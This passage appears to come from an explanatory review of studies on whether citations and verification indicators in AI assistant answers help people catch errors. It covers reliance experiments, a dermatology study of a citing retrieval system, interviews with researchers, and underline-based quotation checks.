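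Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 planners would believe a false claim without a citation, and that adding one raises the number to 530. If 6% of the 530 catch the error, about 500 still believe the claim, roughly as many as without the citation. If all 530 opened the link, 48% would catch the error and only about 275 would still believe the claim.

The calculation assumes that people who believe a claim check it as often as everyone else. If people mostly check what they already doubt, as Ding and colleagues think, those most at risk of believing a false claim are the least likely to check it. Opening the link also doesn't help when the cited page is wrong.

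Citations can also help readers tell good answers from bad ones, even if they raise trust in general. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much people relied on correct and incorrect answers, which is more relevant to safety than a rating of trust. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

Not every reader has to check. One careful checker can expose an error for everyone else, as GPTZero did with KPMG's report, and a program can find broken links before anyone sees the answer. Both are much easier when an answer names its sources.

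### Honest labels

An assistant may save readers effort by telling them which answers have good evidence. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave 21 paid online workers pairs of answers to the same question, one deliberately worse. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing supporting passages, links from each statement to a source, or a note on whether the answer left anything out.

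Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 after seeing the extra information. Links for individual statements changed the most minds. Some workers still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some saw no need for sources on matters of opinion.

The extra information was always true. For example, a worse answer written from memory came with a notice that it had no traceable origin. Assistants rarely give such a warning, and their citations can mislead. The study therefore shows that people respond to honest labels, but not that they can spot a bad citation. Six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on them.

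### Physicians and researchers

Experts are better able to judge a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a retrieval system the researchers built, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

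Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
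| CORA | Switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though the task required them to assess the sources, which few ordinary users do. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, they almost always resisted it.

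The groups are small, and the researchers recorded how supportive the sources seemed but did not control it. A physician who found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, which would produce the same pattern.

The physicians were also right to give weight to apparent support. In the 144 cases where a source seemed to support CORA, CORA was right 121 times. If the physicians had switched to its answer every time, they would have had 121 right answers instead of 101. Across the whole table, they lost more right answers on these questions through excessive caution than through false reliance. They failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA 61 times and gave up a correct answer of their own 17 times.

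Academic researchers seem to check AI answers more than ordinary users do. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing. One copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar. The participants also compared claims with the original papers, and often used one tool to find papers, another to check them and a third to draft the text. They called the work slow, though the study did not time it. Eight people who already use AI for research can't represent researchers in general, but their account fits the experience of Bond and colleagues, who spent most of their effort finding evidence for GPT-4's list.

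### Designs that make checking quicker

One of the eight researchers valued NotebookLM, a Google tool, because it links to the exact place in a paper. With a link to the whole paper, a reader may have to search a long document for one sentence. An assistant can save more time by showing that sentence beside the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sets a strict standard for such quotations in medicine. Each quotation must appear word for word in the source and fully support the claim on its own. The study tests whether models can meet this standard, but not whether clinicians then catch more errors.

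In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed 26 creative professionals editing scripts about climate change with an assistant that quoted research documents. One version showed the quotations as plain text with numbered citations. In the other, a coloured underline indicated whether each quotation matched its source closely (green), partly (yellow) or hardly at all (red), and users could click to open the document at the quoted passage.

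With the underlines, participants hovered over citations about 21 times per task, up from 3.5. They gave each yellow or red underline more attention than each green one. This was justified, because 79 of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red were wrong. But the number of times they opened a source rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance.

Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, colour-coding statements by certainty lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. Those answers had no links, so readers could see that a statement was doubtful but couldn't click through to find out why.

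The storytelling study didn't measure whether participants kept the wrong quotations out of their scripts, so it can't show that the extra attention prevented errors. A green underline means only that the words appear in the document, not that they support the claim.
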